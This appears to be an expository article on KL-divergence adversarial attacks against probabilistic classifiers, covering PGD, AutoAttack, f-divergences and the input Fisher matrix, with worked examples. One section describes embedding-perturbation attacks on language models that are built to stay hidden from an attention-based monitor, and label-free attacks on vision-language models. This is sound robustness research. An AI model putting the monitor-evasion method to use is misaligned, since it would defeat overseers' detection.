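# Divergence-based adversarial examples for probabilistic classifiers and their local approximations

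## Classifiers that output probabilities, and how they are attacked

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for every label in a fixed list. For a photograph of an animal, the output might be 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, though the change is so slight that a person would notice little or nothing. Most research judges an attack by whether it changes the predicted label, for example from cat to dog. A divergence-based attack is a search for the small alteration that most changes the whole list of probabilities, as measured by a divergence such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For very small alterations, linear algebra gives an approximate answer, which researchers have used to build attacks, detect them, train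 more robust classifiers and describe the geometry of the input space.

### Logits, softmax and the Jacobian

Just before the probabilities, a typical classifier computes one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, written z = f(x) for an input x. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A toy classifier with two input numbers and three labels A, B and C is enough to see it work:

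z_A = x₁, z_B = x₂, z_C = 3 − x₁ − x₂

At the input x = (2, 1) the logits are (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the predicted label is A. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Multiplying the logits by ten would keep A as the predicted label but raise its probability to 0.99995, so the scale of the logits affects the classifier's confidence but not its decisions.

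The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per label and one column per input coordinate. In the toy example, its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A perturbation δ, the change an attacker adds to the input, shifts the logits by Jδ. For δ = (−0.1, 0.1), the shift is (−0.1, 0.1, 0), and the probabilities become (0.625, 0.281, 0.094). The toy example is linear, so Jδ is exact for any δ. In a neural network, J varies with the input, so Jδ is an approximation that is accurate only for small δ.

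### The budget, and two meanings of "change"

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a budget ε and allow only perturbations whose norm is at most ε. The two most common norms are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the allowed set is a ball around x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the allowed set is a box around x. For pixel values between 0 and 1, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual budgets as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for the small colour images in CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger ImageNet photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each of them by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

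The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. In the toy example, B's probability overtakes A's where x₁ = x₂. The nearest such point to (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), at ℓ2 distance 0.71 and ℓ∞ distance 0.5. The robust radius therefore depends on the norm, which must be specified.

A norm budget is a crude measure of whether two inputs look the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to perturbations within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and add that even this reduced problem remains largely unsolved.

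Changing the label and changing the distribution are different goals, as the toy example shows. Give the attacker an ℓ2 budget of 0.75. The perturbation (−0.53, 0.53) produces the probabilities (0.436, 0.463, 0.100), which changes the label from A to B. The perturbation (−0.74, 0.14) produces (0.417, 0.370, 0.213). It takes more probability away from A but spreads that probability across both other classes, so A remains the most likely class.

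### The standard attacks

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, where y is the correct label. At the toy's starting point this loss is 0.41 for A, and it grows as A loses probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of this loss with respect to the input as a weighted sum of the rows of J. The correct label's row has weight p_y − 1, and every other row is weighted by its own label's probability. In the toy, the gradient is (−0.425, 0.155).

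The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step that uses the whole budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this ℓ∞ version as the fast gradient sign method. In the toy example, it gives δ = (−ε, ε), which flips the label once ε exceeds 0.5. One gradient computation was enough to severely degrade early classifiers. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack raised a shallow softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% with ε = 0.25.

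Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale. At each iteration the attacker recomputes the gradient, changes the input slightly to increase the loss, and projects the result back into the allowed set, by clipping coordinates for ℓ∞ or shrinking the perturbation for ℓ2. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the sign method as one step of the same maximisation. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

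However, a high loss does not guarantee a new label. In the toy example, with the ℓ2 budget of 0.75, the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy is (−0.74, 0.14), the same one that leaves A as the most probable class. Even if PGD maximised this loss perfectly, it would fail to change the label, although an adversarial example exists within the budget. An attacker who wants a new label does better to maximise another class's logit minus A's.

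Overconfidence also shrinks the gradient, because all the weights in the gradient formula are close to 0 when p_y is close to 1. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by ten changes none of its decisions, but it makes the gradient at (2, 1) about 700 times smaller. With larger factors, as Croce and Hein point out, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

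Their remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that runs without hand-tuning:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself;
- the same procedure on a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled;
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation;
- Square Attack, which queries the classifier's outputs and needs no gradients.

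An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that are robust and that the classifier gets right. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed the suite as a "minimal test" for new defences. This modest claim is right, because surviving four attacks does not prove that a fifth would fail.

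AutoAttack is still the usual way to measure robustness. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, relies on it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of that leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. Classifiers with internal randomness need a variant that averages over random draws; *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 draws. All these percentages measure only whether the predicted label is correct, so they would not change if a perturbation lowered that label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-label problem.

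### Measuring a change of distribution

To register such a change one needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p||q) = Σ p log(p/q),

with the sum running over labels and, here, natural logarithms. It is the average of log(p/q) over labels drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. With the toy's original prediction as p, the perturbation that flips the label to B scores 0.115, and the one that leaves the label at A scores 0.132. A divergence-based attacker would prefer the second, a label-based attacker the first.

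Swapping p and q changes the value of KL, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, if a two-label prediction changes from p = (0.99, 0.01) to q = (0.6, 0.4), then KL(p||q) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.4) = 0.496 − 0.037 = 0.459, while KL(q||p) = 1.175. The values differ because the second label's probability changes by a factor of forty, and the logarithm of that factor has a weight of only 0.01 in the first sum but 0.4 in the second. An attack built on KL must therefore fix an order, usually with the original prediction first.

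KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which have the form Σ q · f(p/q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Four common f-divergences give quite different values for the same pair of predictions.

| Divergence | f(t) | From (0.99, 0.01) to (0.6, 0.4) | In the other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | 0.459 | 1.175 |
| Total variation | ½ \|t − 1\| | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 0.332 | 0.332 |
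| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.634 | 15.364 |

Total variation and squared Hellinger are symmetric. Chi-squared is Σ (p − q)²/q, so it becomes very large when a label that is likely under p has almost no probability under q, as with the second label in the last column.

### Quadratic forms and the ellipse of equal effect

The local approximation also uses a quadratic form, which maps a vector δ to the number δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix. For example, if M has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), the form is 2.5δ₁² + 3δ₁δ₂ + 2.5δ₂². An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. This M has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.

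Suppose δᵀMδ measures the effect of a perturbation δ. The perturbations whose effect is exactly 1 form an ellipse around the input. A perturbation along (1, 1) needs length ½ to reach this ellipse, while one along (1, −1) needs length 1. The input is most sensitive along the ellipse's short axis. An ℓ2 budget of ε corresponds to a circle of radius ε. The largest effect on this circle is 4ε², reached in either direction along the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, because δ and −δ have the same effect. For small δ, the KL divergence between the outputs at x and x + δ is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix.

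### Where the subject comes from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every sample they tried. On MNIST, these changes left no digits correctly classified, while much stronger random noise still left about half correctly classified, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Many of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them.

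Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation a year later. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε, with signs chosen to match the weights, moves the output by εmn. This effect grows with n even when the ℓ∞ budget stays fixed, so an image with thousands of pixels is easy to attack. They argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same to hold, but later measurements are evidence against this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its fast-gradient counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that there are more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The sign method still works well in practice, which suggests that a local approximation can give a useful direction without describing the function accurately over the whole step.

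Both of these approaches need a label, either a wrong one to aim for or the correct one to move away from. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) removed this requirement. It defined the worst perturbation at x as the δ of ℓ2 norm at most ε that maximises the KL divergence between the classifier's output at x and its output at x + δ. This definition uses only the classifier's own predictions, so it also applies to unlabelled data. Virtual adversarial training uses it to train classifiers, penalising them for being sensitive to this perturbation. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) later used essentially the same maximisation to attack classifiers.

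The definition leaves two questions open. The first is how to find the worst perturbation when the input has thousands of coordinates and the divergence depends on all of them in a complicated way. The second is how well we can infer robustness at realistic attack budgets from the divergence's local approximation, which is exact only in the limit as δ approaches zero.

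## Maximising the divergence between two outputs

The worst perturbation of Miyato and colleagues is one case of a general problem. Write p for the classifier's output at x and q for its output at x + δ. The attacker picks a divergence D and solves

maximise D(p, q) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* and treat a classifier as robust at x if even the best δ changes the output only a little. D is usually KL(p||q), also called forward KL.

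### The prediction as its own label

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

KL(p||q) = −Σ p log q − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p log p.

The first term is the cross-entropy between p and q. H(p) is the entropy of the original prediction and does not depend on δ. Maximising KL is therefore equivalent to maximising cross-entropy with the model's own soft prediction p in place of the correct label. For the toy classifier at (2, 1), H(p) is 0.832. The perturbation (−0.74, 0.14) gives a cross-entropy of 0.964, and the difference is the KL of 0.132 found earlier.

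The identity also lets us write the ordinary loss −log q_y as KL(y||q), because a correct label is a distribution y with all its probability on one class and so has zero entropy. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to write the losses of two well-known training methods entirely in terms of KL.

Because p replaces the correct label, the attack also works when the attacker does not know the target's labels. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) studies this case by building adversarial images on some models and testing them on an unknown model trained on other data. Its baseline attacks maximised the entropy of the output. Replacing entropy with the KL divergence from the clean prediction did not improve them, so the divergence objective is not necessarily better than other label-free objectives.

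How much the soft label changes the attack depends on the input. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is q − y for the correct label and q − p for the soft one, so the two gradients differ by p − y for every δ. For a correct prediction of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), no entry of that difference exceeds 0.01 in absolute value. Once the perturbation has lowered the top probability to 0.6, the corresponding gradient entries are −0.40 and −0.39, and the two attacks are nearly the same.

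On a misclassified input, the usual attack and the divergence attack can change the output in opposite directions. Suppose a two-label classifier outputs (0.7, 0.3) and the second label is correct. The usual attack lowers the second label's probability further, making the error worse. If the budget allows the gap between the logits to shift by 1 in either direction, widening it gives (0.86, 0.14) and a KL of 0.090, while narrowing it gives (0.46, 0.54) and a KL of 0.116. The divergence attack therefore narrows the gap, which corrects the mistake. Uncertain inputs fall between these cases. In the toy example, with A as the correct label, p − y is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), which is too large to ignore.

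### Why the search cannot start at x

For a softmax output, log qᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Substituting this into the KL and differentiating with respect to each logit gives qᵢ − pᵢ, a formula that *ROSE* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge of multimodal language models, derives for its own purposes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

∇KL = Jᵀ(q − p),

with J evaluated at x + δ. At δ = 0 the two outputs agree, so q − p is zero and so is the gradient.

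Other smooth divergences also have zero gradient at δ = 0. A divergence is never negative and equals zero when the outputs agree, so δ = 0 is a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Total variation and the Fisher-Rao distance have a kink at δ = 0, as |t| does at t = 0, so their gradients are undefined there.

A single gradient step from x, as in the fast gradient method, therefore achieves nothing. With a correct label, such a step works only because Jᵀ(p − y) is not zero at x. A divergence attack has to start slightly away from x, and the standard way to do this is to add a small random perturbation. In CleverHans, a software library of attacks, the version based on Miyato and colleagues' definition starts from a random vector of length 10⁻⁶.

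Published descriptions sometimes omit this detail. *CIVA* (2026) describes a KL attack called MAD (maximum action deviation) on agents that choose actions from images, and its pseudocode sets δ to zero before computing the first gradient. In exact arithmetic, that procedure would return the original image after any number of steps. In practice, rounding errors might leave tiny non-zero entries in the gradient, which the sign function would turn into full-sized steps in an arbitrary direction.

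### Projected gradient ascent, step by step

With a random start, the PGD procedure carries over almost unchanged:

1. Compute p at the original input and keep it fixed.
2. Draw a small random δ. Wu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel.
3. Compute q at x + δ, and pass q − p backwards through the network to obtain Jᵀ(q − p).
4. Move δ by a fixed step, along the sign of the gradient for an ℓ∞ budget or along the normalised gradient for an ℓ2 budget.
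5. Project δ back into the budget, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then restart from other random points and keep the δ with the largest divergence.

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) give typical settings for step 4 in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*. On CIFAR-10 they take ten steps of 0.007 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, so without the projection a pixel could move more than twice the permitted distance. On MNIST they take 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

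We can follow the maximisation step by step on the toy classifier, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, steps of length 0.25 and a starting point of (−0.01, −0.01).

| Step | δ | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.663, 0.244, 0.093 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | (−0.21, −0.16) | 0.613, 0.238, 0.148 | 0.016 |
| 2 | (−0.43, −0.29) | 0.542, 0.230, 0.229 | 0.068 |
| 3 | (−0.63, −0.40) | 0.459, 0.212, 0.329 | 0.165 |

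The third step takes the perturbation over budget, to a length of 0.76, and the projection shortens it to 0.75. The resulting KL is close to 0.166, the maximum within the budget. It is higher than the cross-entropy perturbation's 0.132 because this perturbation raises the probability of C, the least likely label, to more than three times its original value.

The result also depends on the starting point. From (0.01, 0.01), on the opposite side of x, three steps reach a KL of only 0.078. Further steps converge to 0.100, at a perturbation that raises A's probability to 0.84. Both end points are local maxima, because gradient ascent climbs whichever side of the valley around δ = 0 it starts on. The tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found came from attacks that used a correct label, so they do not show that restarts are unnecessary here.

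### Comparing divergences at a distance

At very small distances the smooth divergences agree up to a constant factor, but at realistic budgets they can differ a great deal. Besides KL, total variation and squared Hellinger, three others are common:

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½KL(p||m) + ½KL(q||m), where m is the average of p and q.
- The Rényi divergence of order α is log(Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α − 1), which approaches KL as α approaches 1.
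- The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions. Picot and colleagues derive its closed form for softmax outputs, 2 arccos(Σ√(pq)).

The table below starts from p = (0.9, 0.1) and moves q steadily towards the other label. The slope is the absolute change in the divergence per unit change in the gap between the two logits, measured at the most extreme q. The last column gives the upper bound over all pairs of distributions.

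| Divergence | q = (0.5, 0.5) | q = (0.1, 0.9) | q = (0.001, 0.999) | Slope at (0.001, 0.999) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL(p\|\|q) | 0.368 | 1.758 | 5.892 | 0.899 | none |
| Reverse KL(q\|\|p) | 0.511 | 1.758 | 2.292 | 0.009 | none |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.495 | 2.093 | 6.697 | 0.999 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.102 | 0.368 | 0.522 | 0.003 | 0.693 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.211 | 0.800 | 1.308 | 0.030 | 2 |
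| Fisher-Rao | 0.927 | 1.855 | 2.435 | 0.032 | 3.142 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 1 |

Forward KL keeps increasing as the attacker pushes the first label's probability towards zero, even long after the label has flipped. Its slope levels off at 0.9, the original probability of that label. The bounded divergences approach their maximum values as q becomes confident, and their slopes shrink towards zero. A gradient search has little to guide it there, and a raw gradient step with a fixed step size would barely move the input.

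When p is fixed, reverse KL is at most log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability in p. For p = (0.9, 0.1) this bound is 2.303, and the most extreme value in the table is close to it.

A bounded divergence is useful for measuring differences, as opposed to attacking a classifier, because a few inputs cannot dominate an average over a dataset the way inputs with very large forward KL can. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL because Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, bounded and numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap.

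Picot and colleagues prove that 1 − cos(d/2) ≤ ½KL(p||q), where d is the Fisher-Rao distance. Since cos(d/2) is Σ√(pq), this means that squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL. A large Fisher-Rao distance therefore guarantees a substantial KL, but the converse fails because KL can grow without limit while d stays below π.

Some divergences produce the same attack. Fisher-Rao, squared Hellinger and the Rényi divergence of order ½ all depend on the outputs only through Σ√(pq), and all increase as that sum falls. They therefore have the same worst perturbation, and their gradients point in the same direction away from δ = 0, so PGD with sign steps or normalised steps would follow the same path under any of them, apart from rounding.

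With three or more labels, however, different perturbations can maximise KL and total variation. In the toy example, the perturbation with the largest KL moves 0.237 of the probability, mostly from A to C. The cross-entropy perturbation (−0.74, 0.14) moves 0.248, the most possible within the budget, from A to both other labels. An attacker using total variation would therefore choose the same perturbation as the standard attack with A as the correct label. The largest KL comes from moving probability mostly to C because KL depends on ratios, and C starts at 0.09, so a modest gain multiplies its probability several times.

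### How much divergence a new label requires

Changing the predicted label requires a minimum amount of KL, which depends only on the two largest probabilities in p. Call them p₁ and p₂. Suppose the second label is to catch up with the first. The cheapest q makes them exactly equal, because going further only adds divergence, so set q₁ = q₂ = s. The cross-entropy is then

−(p₁ + p₂) log s − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, with the sum running over the remaining labels.

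Apart from a constant, this is the cross-entropy of a smaller problem in which the top two labels have merged into one, with probability p₁ + p₂ before the attack and 2s after it. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions agree. The best choice is therefore s = (p₁ + p₂)/2, with every other label left alone. Substituting this into the KL gives the minimum:

KL(p||q) ≥ p₁ log(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ log(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)).

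For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the tie with the smallest divergence from p is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The bound is 0.6 log(1.2/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.6/0.9) = 0.173 − 0.122 ≈ 0.051. Bringing the third label level with the first requires a divergence of 0.198. Tying the runner-up with the top label always requires the smallest divergence, because the expression falls as p₂ rises towards p₁.

The threshold is zero when the two classes are tied and approaches log 2, about 0.693, as the prediction becomes certain. For (0.99, 0.01) it is 0.637. The earlier change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.459, which is below the threshold, so it could not have changed the label.

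This guarantees that if no perturbation in the budget reaches the threshold, none can change the label. In the toy example, the threshold is 0.101, and the largest KL stays below it for ℓ2 budgets up to about 0.60. The true robust radius is 0.71, so the guarantee is valid but somewhat conservative. It requires the true maximum KL or an upper bound on it, but PGD finds only a lower bound. A search that ends at 0.04 does not rule out a perturbation that reaches 0.06.

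Conversely, a KL above the threshold does not imply a new label. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a KL of 0.956, nearly nineteen times the threshold, yet the original label has become more probable. The output (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has a KL of 0.220, more than four times the threshold, but only the two less probable labels have changed places. Both cases occurred in the PGD runs above, where one run ended with A more probable and the other with C ahead of B but A still first.

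Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use the term "pseudo-attack" for a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the top label. As one remedy, they maximise the sum of the ordinary cross-entropy and the KL from the clean prediction. By the soft-label identity, this sum is, up to a constant, twice the cross-entropy with a label halfway between y and p. The sum has a usable gradient at δ = 0 whenever p differs from y, but maximising it does not in general prevent pseudo-attacks. In the toy example, with A as the correct class and an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, the maximum lies near (−0.75, −0.02), where A is still the top label with a probability of 0.42.

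### Attacks on language and vision-language models

A language model is also a probabilistic classifier. Its labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, and it outputs a distribution over the next token. The best-documented recent attack of this kind is in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026). The attacker adds a vector to each token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. These vectors are chosen to maximise the KL divergence between the attacked and clean next-token distributions, while the sum of their squared lengths stays within a budget.

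A second constraint keeps the attack hidden from a monitor. The model's attention heads score the earlier tokens and turn the scores into weights with a softmax. The monitor measures how widely each head spreads its weights. This measure is close to zero when a head concentrates on one token and largest when it weights all of them equally. The attacker must keep a weighted average of this measure under a threshold.

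Nguyen and Zhu identify perturbations that the monitor cannot detect because they leave every attention score, and so every weight, unchanged. These perturbations can still alter the content that the heads pass on. For a given prompt, the resulting divergence cannot exceed log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest clean token probability, because the objective is reverse KL, with the attacked distribution first, and a softmax gives every token a positive clean probability. This limit may be high for a large vocabulary, but Nguyen and Zhu overstate the effect when they argue that, if such a perturbation exists, only the budget limits it and the divergence could otherwise become arbitrarily large.

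They test the measure on two small language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, and report substantial shifts in the output distribution. These shifts are evidence that the models are sensitive to changes in their embeddings, but they do not establish a practical attack through a chat window, because an altered embedding may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Images avoid this difficulty because an attacker can change pixels almost continuously, but the best-known label-free attacks on vision-language models use related objectives instead. *QAVA* (2025) asks a model random questions about an image, uses the model's own answers as hard labels, and searches from a randomly perturbed start for an image that produces different answers.

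*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) instead uses PGD to maximise the entropy of the next-token distribution over the most likely tokens, averaged across several open models. For k tokens, maximising entropy is the same as minimising KL(q||u), where u gives each token probability 1/k. The attack therefore moves the output towards complete uncertainty, whatever the clean prediction was. If the clean prediction is already uncertain, a divergence attack might make the model confidently wrong.

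Even a large next-token divergence measures only one step of a longer answer, and it may come from very few tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* compared models' outputs under prompts with and without information about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, the top 20 tokens, from vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for more than 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

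## The quadratic approximation and the Fisher matrix

For small perturbations, the quadratic approximation introduced earlier can replace projected gradient ascent:

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ δᵀG(x)δ.

Here G(x) is the input Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column per input coordinate. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the right-hand side is at most ½λε², where λ is the top eigenvalue of G(x). It reaches this value at ±εv, where v is a corresponding unit eigenvector.

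### The derivation

Write pᵢ(x) for the probability of label i at input x, gᵢ for the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to x, and Hᵢ for the matrix of its second derivatives. The divergence is

KL(p||q) = Σ pᵢ [log pᵢ(x) − log pᵢ(x + δ)].

A Taylor expansion of the second logarithm around x gives

log pᵢ(x + δ) = log pᵢ(x) + gᵢᵀδ + ½ δᵀHᵢδ + third-order terms.

When we substitute this into the divergence, the constants log pᵢ(x) cancel, which leaves

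KL(p||q) = −(Σ pᵢgᵢ)ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ(Σ pᵢHᵢ)δ + third-order terms.

The linear term is zero. The gradient of log pᵢ is gᵢ = ∇pᵢ/pᵢ, so pᵢgᵢ = ∇pᵢ. Summing over labels gives the gradient of Σ pᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 at every input.

For the quadratic term, differentiate ∇pᵢ/pᵢ once more:

Hᵢ = ∇²pᵢ/pᵢ − gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Multiplying by pᵢ and summing turns the first part into the second derivative of Σ pᵢ, which is again zero. What remains is −Σ pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ, and the two minus signs cancel. With

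G(x) = Σ pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ,

the result is KL(p||q) = ½ δᵀG(x)δ plus third-order terms, so G is the Hessian of the divergence at δ = 0. Zhang and colleagues give the same steps in an appendix. Kenway (2018), in *Vulnerability of Deep Learning*, had already reached the formula while applying methods from statistical physics to neural networks, and proposed the top eigenvector as a way to generate adversarial data.

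Although G is a matrix of second derivatives of the KL, it contains only first derivatives of the network, which take much less computation than second derivatives. The curvature of the logits affects the KL only at third order and above. ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, are piecewise linear and have no derivative where the pieces join. The derivation holds for them as long as x and x + δ lie in the same piece.

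The sum in G weights each label by the model's own probability, so it doesn't depend on the correct label. If we kept only the correct label's term, we would get the matrix g_y g_yᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along the ordinary cross-entropy gradient.

In most of machine learning, "Fisher matrix" means the matrix built from gradients with respect to the network's weights, not its input. The same Taylor expansion applies, but it measures how much the prediction changes when the weights change and the input stays fixed. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use this weight version to detect attacks. Even for a small network with about a million weights, it has about 10¹² entries, while G for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries.

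### The Fisher matrix as a variance

For a softmax classifier, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient gᵢ is therefore row i of the Jacobian J minus the average row, with each row weighted by its label's probability. Substituting this into G gives

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j.

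Let u = Jδ be the change in the logits that δ causes, to first order. Then

δᵀGδ = Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)² = Var(u).

The quantity δᵀGδ is the variance of the change in a label's logit when the label is drawn at random with the model's own probabilities, and half of it is the estimated KL. A perturbation that raises every logit by the same amount has zero variance, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. Changing the logit of an improbable label also adds little to the variance. For example, if only the logit of a label with probability 0.001 changes, and it rises by 1, the variance is just under 0.001.

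The variance is zero whenever all the logits shift equally, so the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has rank K − 1 for K labels, and the rank of G is at most K − 1. Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound of K, which is correct but can be lowered by one. For a CIFAR-10 image with ten labels, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are positive. In the other 3,063 or more dimensions, a small perturbation shifts all ten logits equally and does not change the prediction, to this order of approximation.

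### A worked example

Take a classifier with two input numbers, three labels A, B and C, and logits (x₁, x₂, 0). At x = (log 6, log 3), or about (1.79, 1.10), its prediction is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The rows of J are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so G is the part of diag(p) − ppᵀ that belongs to A and B:

G = [[0.24, −0.18], [−0.18, 0.21]].

The diagonal entries are 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.3 × 0.7, and the off-diagonal entry is −0.6 × 0.3. The eigenvalues are 0.406 and 0.044. The top eigenvector is v = (−0.736, 0.677), which lowers A's logit and raises B's. For a step of length 0.5 along v, the estimate is ½ × 0.406 × 0.25 = 0.0507 for either sign of v.

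| Perturbation | Probabilities of A, B, C | Top label | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5v | 0.444, 0.450, 0.107 | B | 0.0507 | 0.0532 |
| −0.5v | 0.734, 0.181, 0.085 | A | 0.0507 | 0.0469 |

The estimate is 5% too low for one sign and 8% too high for the other. It also doesn't distinguish the sign that changes the label from the one that makes A more probable. Zhao and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher loss. The true worst perturbation of this length is only about one degree from v and has a KL of 0.0533.

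Even a 5% error in the estimate can invalidate a guarantee. At this prediction, the KL threshold for a label change is 0.0510, just above the largest estimate at length 0.5. Substituting the estimate for the true maximum would therefore imply that no perturbation of length 0.5 can change the label, but the table shows one that does. The logits of A and B differ by log 2, so the robust radius is 0.693/√2 = 0.490, whereas the estimate does not reach the threshold until length 0.501.

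The example also shows that a published bound on λ is too low. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues state that λ is at most the largest value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times ‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the greatest factor by which J stretches any perturbation. Here ‖J‖ is 1, so the bound is 0.24, well below the actual 0.406. Their appendix gives the correct bound, which is twice as large (0.48 here). Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) never exceeds ¼, the correct bound implies that λ never exceeds ½‖J‖².

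### Why the two signs differ

An exact formula explains the discrepancy. Suppose the logits change by u, so that z becomes z + u. For each label, log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = log E[exp u] − uᵢ, where E is the average over labels drawn from p. Averaging this over the labels gives

KL(p||q) = log E[exp u] − E[u].

If the logits are linear in δ, as they are in the example, then u = Jδ exactly. The logarithm on the right is the cumulant generating function of u, a standard object in probability. Its expansion begins with the mean, which cancels, and continues

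KL(p||q) = ½ κ₂ + ⅙ κ₃ + 1/24 κ₄ + …

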